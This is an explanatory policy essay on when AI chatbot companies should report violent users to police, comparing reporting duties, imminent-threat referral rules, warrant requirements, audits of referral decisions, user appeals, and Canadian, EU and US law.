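Crisis services mostly deal with people who may harm themselves. ThroughLine, a New Zealand start-up, wants to offer similar help to people drawn to violent extremism. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already hired it to direct users who need help with self-harm, domestic violence or eating disorders to its network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026).

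The new tool would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services. In April 2026 ThroughLine was testing the technology but had not set a release date. It was also discussing the project with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism that began after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand.

The best argument for the tool is that it could work at a very low PPV. If 999 of every 1,000 users offered help were only curious about an extremist group, most of them would lose little by closing the window. The one in danger of joining the group might accept help months before he had done anything the police could act on. Taylor also says people in distress tell a chatbot things they would be too embarrassed to tell a person, and that if the chatbot shuts down the conversation, "no one knows that happened".

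Someone committed to an attack can refuse the help. Many people decline support from Britain's Prevent programme, even though it has trained mentors and local panels. There is also no evidence yet that the tool would change anybody's mind. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, called the tool a good idea but told Reuters that its success may depend on follow-up and the quality of the services it leads to.

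ThroughLine also hasn't decided whether it would ever alert the authorities. Taylor said any such feature would take into account the risk of provoking the user. If the tool reported users to the police, it would need a second, much higher threshold, and users would have a reason to avoid it. A 2025 study from New York University's Stern school, cited by Reuters, found that heavier moderation had driven sympathisers of militant groups to less regulated services such as Telegram.

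### Reports like those banks file

Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, wants lawmakers to make chatbot companies file suspicious-activity reports. Banks file them when a transaction may be linked to crime, and don't have to establish that a crime took place.

His proposal is strongest where the police can learn something that the company can't. An officer can find out within minutes that police once removed guns from a user's home, as they had in Tumbler Ridge, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had only the chats. The proposal also takes the decision away from a company that may prefer not to reveal how its product answered someone planning to kill. Officers would also have more to work with than a list of search terms. In the New York Times article that The Star reprinted, Marple said a chat is in some ways easier to judge than a search for "how to bomb" because it contains much more.

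German's objection about police time applies strongly here. If the invented company sent every flag, officers would receive about 100,000 reports a year instead of 1,144. At two hours each, reading them and checking records would take about 115 officers working full time. Police forces around the world could manage that between them, but it covers only the paperwork. If officers also visited a tenth of the flagged users, they would make about 10,000 visits, nearly all to harmless people. Germany's federal police already struggle with about twice as many reports of suspected child abuse images, which are easier to judge because they usually include a picture that is either illegal or not.

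Sean Zadig's objection that a reporting duty could make companies agents of the state rests on the American ban on unreasonable searches. The ban applies to the government, so a private company can generally scan its own service for threats without a warrant. If a court decided that the company was searching on the government's orders, its searches would have to meet the same standard as police searches. A man arrested with a rifle and a list of names could then ask the judge to exclude his messages from the trial, and perhaps any evidence the police found through them.

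This objection applies less to a duty to report threats a company has already found than to a duty to search for them. American law on child abuse images requires companies to report the images they find but not to search for them. Lawmakers could set the same rule for threats, but a company could then avoid the duty by searching less carefully, and the police might receive fewer reports of real attackers than they do now.

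### Referral only for specific and imminent threats

The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 988 and 911* proposes a narrower rule, under which companies would refer users to the police only after human review, and only for credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence. Companies could use their discretion over conversations that are worrying but not clearly illegal, and could direct people in crisis to 988. The law would require each company to publish a policy on violent users and would hold it accountable for following that policy in good faith, but would not impose a general duty to monitor conversations.

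This approach would concentrate police time on the people most likely to be dangerous. A reviewer can point to a named victim and a date, and an officer can check them, perhaps by calling the victim. The approach also lets companies offer something to the much larger number of distressed users who have no plan to hurt anyone. Zadig's objection would be much weaker because the law would not order companies to search.

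The main objection is that some attackers never type anything specific. The Las Vegas driver, for example, never mentioned a target. OpenAI's managers saw no credible and imminent plan in the Tumbler Ridge chats. The proposal's discretion for less clear cases might have allowed a referral, but it would also have allowed the decision they made. Marple would presumably say that a company with something to hide should not have that discretion.

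A specific threat is also easier to make than to carry out. The user who threatened in July to bomb Anthropic's headquarters gave a target, a weapon and a time. The only difficult question was whether the threat was credible, and including the word "credible" in a policy isn't enough to settle that.

### No access without a warrant

In January 2026, the American advocacy groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay published model legislation that starts from users' privacy. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) would bar any government body from forcing a company to hand over chat logs without a wiretap warrant, which is normally harder to get than an ordinary search warrant.

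The draft is less clear about referrals than its summary suggests. The summary says that the bill would stop companies from giving law enforcement access to chats "without the proper warrant", which seems to rule out voluntary referrals. But the legal text restricts only what the government may compel, so a company could still call the police voluntarily. The text also exempts processing chat logs "for purposes of user safety" from its limits on profiling, so companies could presumably keep scanning for threats.

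Under a warrant requirement, a judge independent of the company and the police would decide whether there is enough suspicion to read someone's private thoughts. This would protect people who use a chatbot as a diary, and might encourage them to keep talking. It would also limit how far reporting could spread. In August 2025 Futurism collected warnings that OpenAI's criteria would widen under public and government pressure, and the company has since stopped requiring that a user reveal a target, method and time before it reports them.

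But if the law also barred voluntary referrals, as the summary implies, it would keep the police from learning about some of the most dangerous users. Police need grounds for suspicion before they can ask for a warrant, and when someone confides only in a chatbot, the company may be the only one that has those grounds. In the case of the former girlfriend in Florida, no officer would have had a reason to ask a judge for the man's chats without OpenAI's referral.

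Lawmakers could instead let a company give the police a name and a short description of the threat, and require a warrant for the transcript. Officers could then warn a potential victim the same day, but without knowing how the user had phrased the threat. San Francisco police have already had this problem with Anthropic.

Section 7 of the model bill might work against the bill's privacy rules. It would make a company liable for injuries its chatbot causes to users, even if the company had taken all reasonable care. If courts applied that to a user hurt in an attack he had planned with the chatbot's help, companies would have a strong incentive to end chats and ban accounts at the slightest sign of danger.

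### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement between these proposals is about facts that researchers could measure. Marple's proposal depends on how much information police records add to a flag. To raise a raw flag in the invented example from 0.18 per cent to the 4.8 per cent threshold, something in the records would have to be about 28 times as common among flagged attackers as among flagged harmless people, which is a likelihood ratio of 28. Pretrial risk tools, which rely heavily on criminal records, reach ratios of only about 2 to 6. If police records do no better with chatbot users, checking them could not make up for skipping the company's review.

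The same records could be very useful after a review. With a likelihood ratio of 5, they would raise the probability of a threat in a typical reviewed case from 12.6 to about 42 per cent. That favours having the company's staff read the conversation first and the police then check their records before anyone visits the user.

Supporters of the NYU approach need to know what share of attackers say something specific to a chatbot in time to act on it. A narrow rule will miss few attackers if nine in ten do, but if only three in ten do, companies will have to refer vaguer cases or accept missing most attackers. The studies of school attackers and active shooters can't supply this figure because they mostly measured what attackers said to other people.

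The police response to a referral matters to all three proposals. A phone call from an officer who has read the whole conversation may do a harmless user very little damage, while an armed team at the door can do a great deal. The response also affects how many attacks a referral prevents, so a company that doesn't know how the police will respond can't estimate either *B* or *C*. It should ask the police force concerned before it sets a threshold. It would also have to account for delays, since general-purpose chatbots can't contact an American emergency call centre directly, as Police1's *When AI sees a crisis but cannot call 911* explains.

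Privacy advocates and supporters of wider reporting also make different assumptions about which users keep quiet for fear of being reported. If referrals mainly deter people who make threats to chatbots as a joke, the police lose little useful information and waste less time. But if referrals deter frightened people who would otherwise have accepted help, a warrant rule could prevent more violence than a reporting duty, even though the police would know less.

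## How referral decisions could be audited and challenged

The companies hold most of the evidence that could settle these disputes, and they publish little of it. When OpenAI announced about 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026, it did not say which countries or agencies received them. Rijo points out that it also omitted how many concerned threats to a particular person, how many led to an arrest, how the total compared with earlier quarters, and how many users or conversations the referrals came from.

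The most useful missing figure is how many flagged conversations the reviewers read. They referred one in ten if they read 2,000 that quarter, but only one in 1,000 if they read 200,000. Without at least a rough count, outsiders can't judge whether reviewers are too cautious or too quick to call the police.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI says the report will explain how it detects and responds to violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". It has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The examples could help readers understand the work, but OpenAI will choose them and is unlikely to include false alarms, such as a police visit to a novelist.

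OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page mostly gives figures for requests governments make to the company, rather than referrals the company makes to them. The table combines the page's figures with those in an earlier OpenAI report.

| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | Of these, requests where OpenAI disclosed data | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For account data, without the content of chats | 224 | 146 | 620 |
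| For content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Governments made 28 emergency requests to OpenAI in six months, while OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the following three. At those rates, OpenAI volunteers information about 14 times as often as the authorities ask for it in an emergency. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for one of ten emergency requests. The figures don't show why it disclosed nothing for the other nine, but somebody at the company had checked whether the authorities had a good enough reason for asking. When OpenAI itself decides that there is an emergency, nobody outside the company checks whether its reason is good enough.

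OpenAI can count the reports it initiates. The same page lists 126,597 reports of child abuse material to NCMEC for January to June 2026, but it has no equivalent figure for violence.

### What the published policies leave out

*AI Accomplices?*, a paper by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, looks at how Anthropic, Baidu and Meta approach violent content. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published it on 23 November 2026. According to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Aaronson and Moreno looked for the chain of decisions between a flag and a call to the police, starting with the three companies' websites.

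Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies say what the company may do, but not who does it, how quickly, against what threshold, or what happens to the conversations that reviewers dismiss. Meta's Llama models pose a further difficulty because anyone can download them. When someone runs a copy on their own computer, Meta doesn't see the chat, so there is no referral decision to audit.

Cheon and colleagues found that even the published rules can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's April 2026 post limits police referrals to imminent and credible risks of harm to others, but its later privacy policy still allows it to share information with governments to protect property, among other purposes. Neither document states which takes precedence. When three of the researchers independently judged what six companies' policies disclosed on eight points, they disagreed on seven of the 48 judgements. An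 ordinary user would have to work out what a company's rules were before arguing that the company broke them.

Studies of this kind can show that a company has not published a threshold, but finding out whether its staff apply one consistently requires examining the decisions themselves.

### Examining the decisions

An auditor would need a log showing when and why the software flagged a conversation, who read it, what they decided, which written criterion they relied on, and what they sent to the police. The times of these steps alone would show how long it took anyone to act on the Florida analyst's first violent message, and whether Anthropic's delay from Friday to Tuesday was unusual.

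A second group of trained reviewers could judge a sample of the conversations without knowing what the first group had decided. The sample should include both referrals and dismissals, or the second group could guess the earlier decisions. OpenAI makes so few referrals that auditors could reread all of them. At two hours each, 200 referrals would take one person about ten weeks. If the two groups often disagreed, that would suggest the criteria were unclear, but it wouldn't show which group was right.

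Auditors could also slip invented conversations into the reviewers' queue, such as a murder scene from a novel, a furious rant about a former wife, and a plan with a named victim and a date. About 250 invented plans would let them estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share that reviewers refer to the police. Someone would have to intercept each referral before it reached the police. Invented cases can also be too easy, as the simulated messages in Verily's test were, so auditors would do better to adapt real conversations that reviewers had disagreed about. Even then, the test would measure whether reviewers follow the criteria, not whether the criteria identify people who would attack.

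The company needs to learn what the police found to have evidence about the people themselves. OpenAI's reports on the Florida and Brazilian cases reached local investigators through the FBI, so GNET, a research network that studies how extremists use technology, somewhat overstates the problem when it says there is no established channel for passing a platform's safety signals to counterterrorism or law enforcement. But nothing public suggests that the police routinely tell OpenAI what happened next.

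A short form would be enough for an officer to record whether anyone had visited the user, whether a victim had already received threats, whether there was an illegal gun, and whether the user had an explanation that checked out. The police may be reluctant to give a private company details about a suspect, so they could send the forms to the auditor, who would give the company only totals. The auditor should also record how thoroughly the officers investigated. A force that makes one phone call will find fewer guns than one that searches the house, so a company shouldn't treat a phone call that turns up nothing as evidence of a false alarm.

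Comparing error rates between groups is harder because a company usually doesn't know a user's race or whether he is autistic, and collecting that information to check for bias would create another sensitive file about him. Language is easier to check because it is visible in the conversation. Auditors could translate the same harmless conversations into Portuguese, Korean and Arabic and compare how many the reviewers refer in each language. If reviewers referred 5 per cent in one language and 15 per cent in another, about 140 conversations in each would give auditors an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. Using identical conversations matters because a difference in ordinary referral rates might only mean that one group had made more serious threats.

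Outside auditors have already started working inside OpenAI on other subjects. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The pilot's protocols cover secure on-site workspace, conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of results. The same arrangements could suit an audit of referrals, where auditors would handle users' private messages.

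Rereading 10,000 conversations for an audit intrudes on the privacy of 10,000 users, nearly all of them harmless, because another stranger reads what they wrote. The auditors could remove names and rely on conversations that a reviewer has already opened, but some users would still object if they knew.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Auditors can find false alarms by checking the referrals. To find misses, they have to check the conversations that reviewers dismissed, and there are far too many to read in full, so they would have to sample. If they reread 10,000 dismissed flags, chosen at random, and found no dangerous case, that would not show that the reviewers miss nobody, because a sample can leave out rare cases.

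Let *p* be the true share of dangerous cases among the dismissed flags. The chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

largest plausible share = about 3 / *n*

If auditors check a random sample of 10,000 dismissed flags and find no missed threats, the statistical rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the miss rate at about 0.03 per cent. If the company dismissed 100,000 flags that year, that result would still be compatible with about 30 missed threats.

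The invented company's reviewers dismissed about 99,000 people, 36 of whom were attackers. A random sample of 10,000 would contain between three and four attackers on average, and would contain none only about 2 per cent of the time. But the auditors would also have to recognise them, from the same messages that did not alarm the first reviewers. If they would recognise only half of the dangerous cases, finding none in the sample is compatible with 60 misses per 100,000 instead of 30. The audit would never find an attacker whose messages were no different from those of harmless people, however large the sample.

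If exactly one of 100,000 dismissed flags was a real threat, auditors would have to reread 95,000 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of including it.

The auditors could do better by concentrating on the difficult cases. Suppose reviewers had hesitated over 2,000 of the 100,000 dismissed flags, perhaps because two of them disagreed. The auditors could reread all 2,000, plus 8,000 chosen at random from the other 98,000. If they found no misses, they could rule out more than about 37. That guarantee is slightly weaker than a simple random sample gives, but the auditors would be much more likely to find misses if most were among the difficult cases, as they probably are. The Tumbler Ridge account, which about a dozen employees had discussed, would have been in the group where auditors reread every flag.

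Random sampling is impractical for estimating how many attackers the software missed. If auditors sampled 10,000 of the invented chatbot's billion users and found no attackers, that result would be compatible with 300,000 unflagged attackers, when there are really 20. Auditors would instead have to take a list of people convicted of attacks and check whether each had an account and whether the software had flagged it. This would give a direct but rough estimate of sensitivity. If the software had flagged eight of ten known attackers, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. The estimate would also leave out attackers who used an account nobody could connect to them.

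Auditors can't use any of these methods to count the attacks that referrals prevented, because even a perfect log can't show what a user would have done without the police visit. OpenAI says its referrals are "disrupting violent plots". An auditor could check a more modest claim, for example that officers found a weapon and a written plan after 15 of 200 referrals, though some of those 15 people might have abandoned their plans anyway.

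### What a wrongly reported user can do

Suppose the police visit a man because reviewers misread his screenplay about a fired accountant. He explains, and the officers leave. He may not know which company reported him, what it sent, or who else now has a copy.

Cheon and colleagues found none among the six companies that says it tells users after a referral. Five have a principle of telling users when a government requests their data, and Google and Meta say they will do so later if an emergency prevents immediate notice. So a user may eventually hear about a police request but never about a report the company made on its own initiative.

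A company can have good reasons not to tell a user about a referral immediately. A man who learns that a company has reported his threats against a former girlfriend might destroy evidence, or blame her. Cheon and colleagues recommend telling the user once the danger has passed, and recording the reasons for any delay. But it is hard to decide when the danger has passed, and a cautious company could always wait longer. It could set a date, perhaps six months after the referral, when someone who had not worked on the case must either approve the notice or write down why not. Under American health privacy law, patients can ask for a list of certain disclosures of their records. This is a weaker alternative because it protects only people who suspect something and know to ask.

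The user then needs a way to appeal. OpenAI lets people appeal a ban, but getting an account back does not correct a report that the police already have. A useful appeal would go to someone who did not make the original decision and who could send a correction to every agency that received the report. In the Brazilian case, a correction sent only to the FBI might never have reached the officers who acted on the report. The company should also take account of what the police find. Google refused to restore the accounts of the two fathers whose medical photographs it had reported, even after the police cleared them.

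Few users will win an appeal without the full conversation, including the chatbot's replies. If a flagged screenwriter's chat began with a request for help with the second act, that message could clear him, but a ban might lock him out of his only copy. A company that makes a referral should therefore preserve the whole chat and give it to the user or his lawyer on request.

This is hard to combine with another protection. Cheon and colleagues want companies to send the police only relevant excerpts, because a long chat can also reveal a user's illness, debts or affairs. But the Brazilian farmer's lawyer objects to a record that leaves out ChatGPT's answers. A sensible compromise would be to send each threatening message with the exchanges immediately around it, and tell the police that the rest exists and how to request it through a court.

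The police record is probably the hardest part to correct. The entry may be accurate, because a company did report the man on that date. He needs the police to add a note that officers found nothing, or to delete the entry. European data protection law gives people rights to see and correct what the police hold about them, though the police can refuse access to protect an investigation. In the United States, the Privacy Act lets citizens and permanent residents ask federal agencies to correct their records, but it allows agencies such as the FBI to exempt law enforcement files. Local police follow their own states' rules.

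A company shouldn't treat a low number of appeals as proof that its referrals are accurate, because hardly anyone will appeal if the company doesn't tell people it has reported them.

### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada has come closest to writing rules specifically for these referrals. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* urged ministers to bring consumer chatbots under online harms law immediately. The government has since proposed Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Commission that could impose penalties. The bill had not become law by 19 October 2026, when the government tabled a statement on how it might affect constitutional rights.

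According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, the Commission would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP about content that "may signal" that a person will cause death or serious harm to someone else. This summary doesn't require the harm to be imminent, so the guidelines could be looser than OpenAI's published criteria. They could also be stricter, since the Commission would have to consider users' freedom of expression when writing them. A guideline is also weaker than a legal duty, though a company that ignored one and missed an attacker would be under pressure to justify its decision.

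The bill would impose a firmer duty at an earlier stage. When a user expresses an intention to hurt himself or others, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation, direct him to immediately available support, and provide human interaction. Providing human interaction could be expensive if the software flagged 100,000 harmless people a year, but it would let someone talk to the user before anyone decided whether to call the police. None of the companies' public descriptions of their reviews mentions talking to the user first.

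People could complain to the Commission about companies that break the rules. It isn't clear that this would help a harmless user whom a company had reported, because a company that followed the guidelines but was wrong about him might have broken no rule. The government describes a specific right to have a decision reconsidered only for content that social media services take down.

The Department of Justice Canada's statement on constitutional rights for *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect. A law that authorises a search should intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary. Sean Zadig's objection could therefore arise in Canada too, if courts treated companies that follow the guidelines as agents of the state.

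The government excluded private messaging from the bill to preserve privacy, and said it wanted to focus on services where content can spread publicly and quickly. A conversation with a chatbot doesn't spread publicly either. The case for including chatbots therefore depends on what the chatbot itself says, such as encouraging a user to hurt someone, and on how much danger private chats reveal.

### Article 18 and the American states

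The European Union has a reporting duty that may apply. Under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, any hosting service that becomes aware of information raising suspicion of a crime involving "a threat to the life or safety of a person or persons" must promptly inform the police or courts of the country concerned. The duty also covers crimes that are likely to happen, and the threat doesn't have to be imminent.

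Whether it covers chatbots depends on whether they are hosting services, which the Act defines as services that store information provided by users at their request. ChatGPT fits this definition reasonably well, because it keeps users' messages so that they can return to them. But most people use a chatbot to get answers, not to store what they typed, so a company could argue that the storage is incidental. Legislators adopted the Act in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the text doesn't mention chatbots. OpenAI publishes annual transparency reports under the Act, so it evidently accepts that the Act covers some of its services, but this doesn't settle whether private chats are included.

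If Article 18 does apply, "suspicion" could be a much lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk". A reviewer might suspect a crime in hundreds of cases where she would not call the risk imminent. The Act limits the effect somewhat by banning governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, so a company must report a threat only once it knows about it. The Act also requires a hosting service to tell a user why it suspended his account, but doesn't require it to tell him that it reported him to the police.

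American legislators have mostly focused on other problems. State legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026), which is mainly about companion chatbots and young users. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services, beginning in July 2027. A legislature could require the same count for police referrals without changing when companies make them. The NYU proposal goes further because it would require a company to follow its published policy in good faith, and the company would need records to show that it did.

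Prosecutors can obtain records in individual cases. The Daily Wire's *The Next Radical Shooter May Have An AI Assistant* reports that Florida has subpoenaed OpenAI for records about threats of harm and its cooperation with law enforcement, as part of a criminal investigation into the shooting at Florida State University. But investigators who start from a missed attacker have little reason to count the harmless people the company reported.

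### Lawsuits over missed attackers

Lawsuits also usually follow a missed threat. In April 2026, Reuters described a growing number that accuse AI companies of failing to stop violence, or even enabling it. On 3 December, a coalition called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, urging them to do more to prevent people from planning gun violence with their products, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

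A flag that nobody acted on can be powerful evidence to a jury. Lior's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* describes a lawsuit by the father of a Florida man who killed himself after becoming attached to Google's Gemini. The suit says Google had flagged the man's account 38 times in five weeks. To judge whether Google should have recognised the danger, jurors would need to know how many other accounts had 38 flags and how many of those users came to harm. The father can't supply those figures, and Google might prefer not to reveal how many such accounts it has.

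People whom a company wrongly reports are less likely to sue, because many don't know who reported them and an honest mistake doesn't by itself break American privacy law. Suppose a company expects to pay $10 million for each attacker it misses and $2,000 for each harmless user it reports. Under the threshold formula, it would save money by reporting anyone whose chance of attacking is above about 0.02 per cent. In the invented example, that includes even the users whom its reviewers dismissed. The company's threshold would be about 1/240 of the 4.8 per cent threshold that came from weighing the harm to everybody.

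Similar incentives may already inflate the number of reports to NCMEC. Nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether lawsuits have also inflated referrals for violent threats. OpenAI loosened its criteria before the public learned about the Tumbler Ridge account, and it hasn't published how many referrals it made in earlier quarters. Companies also have reasons to limit referrals, such as the bad publicity if police visit an innocent user and the risk of giving police evidence about their own chatbot.

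Fear of lawsuits could also lead a company to look less closely. If 38 flags can hurt it in court, it may prefer software that raises fewer, or reviewers who write less down. It may also avoid audits, because a list of 30 dangerous conversations that reviewers wrongly dismissed would be useful to a victim's lawyer. American hospitals had this problem when doctors reviewed each other's mistakes, and most states now keep such reviews out of malpractice trials. Legislators could protect referral audits in the same way. Victims would still need to be able to obtain the original conversations and the record of what the company did with them, because otherwise a company could hide a bad decision by auditing it.

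Lior (2026) argues in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that a legal duty to protect or warn could make companies' liability clearer. Cheon and colleagues describe the proposed duty as narrow and applied by courts case by case. It might reduce unnecessary reports if courts accepted that a company had met the duty when trained staff read the conversation, applied a published standard and recorded their reasons, even if the user later attacked someone. But courts would work out what counts as reasonable care mostly in cases where somebody had died, and hindsight would make the warning signs look obvious. Until there were enough rulings to clarify the duty's limits, a careful company lawyer would probably advise reporting more.
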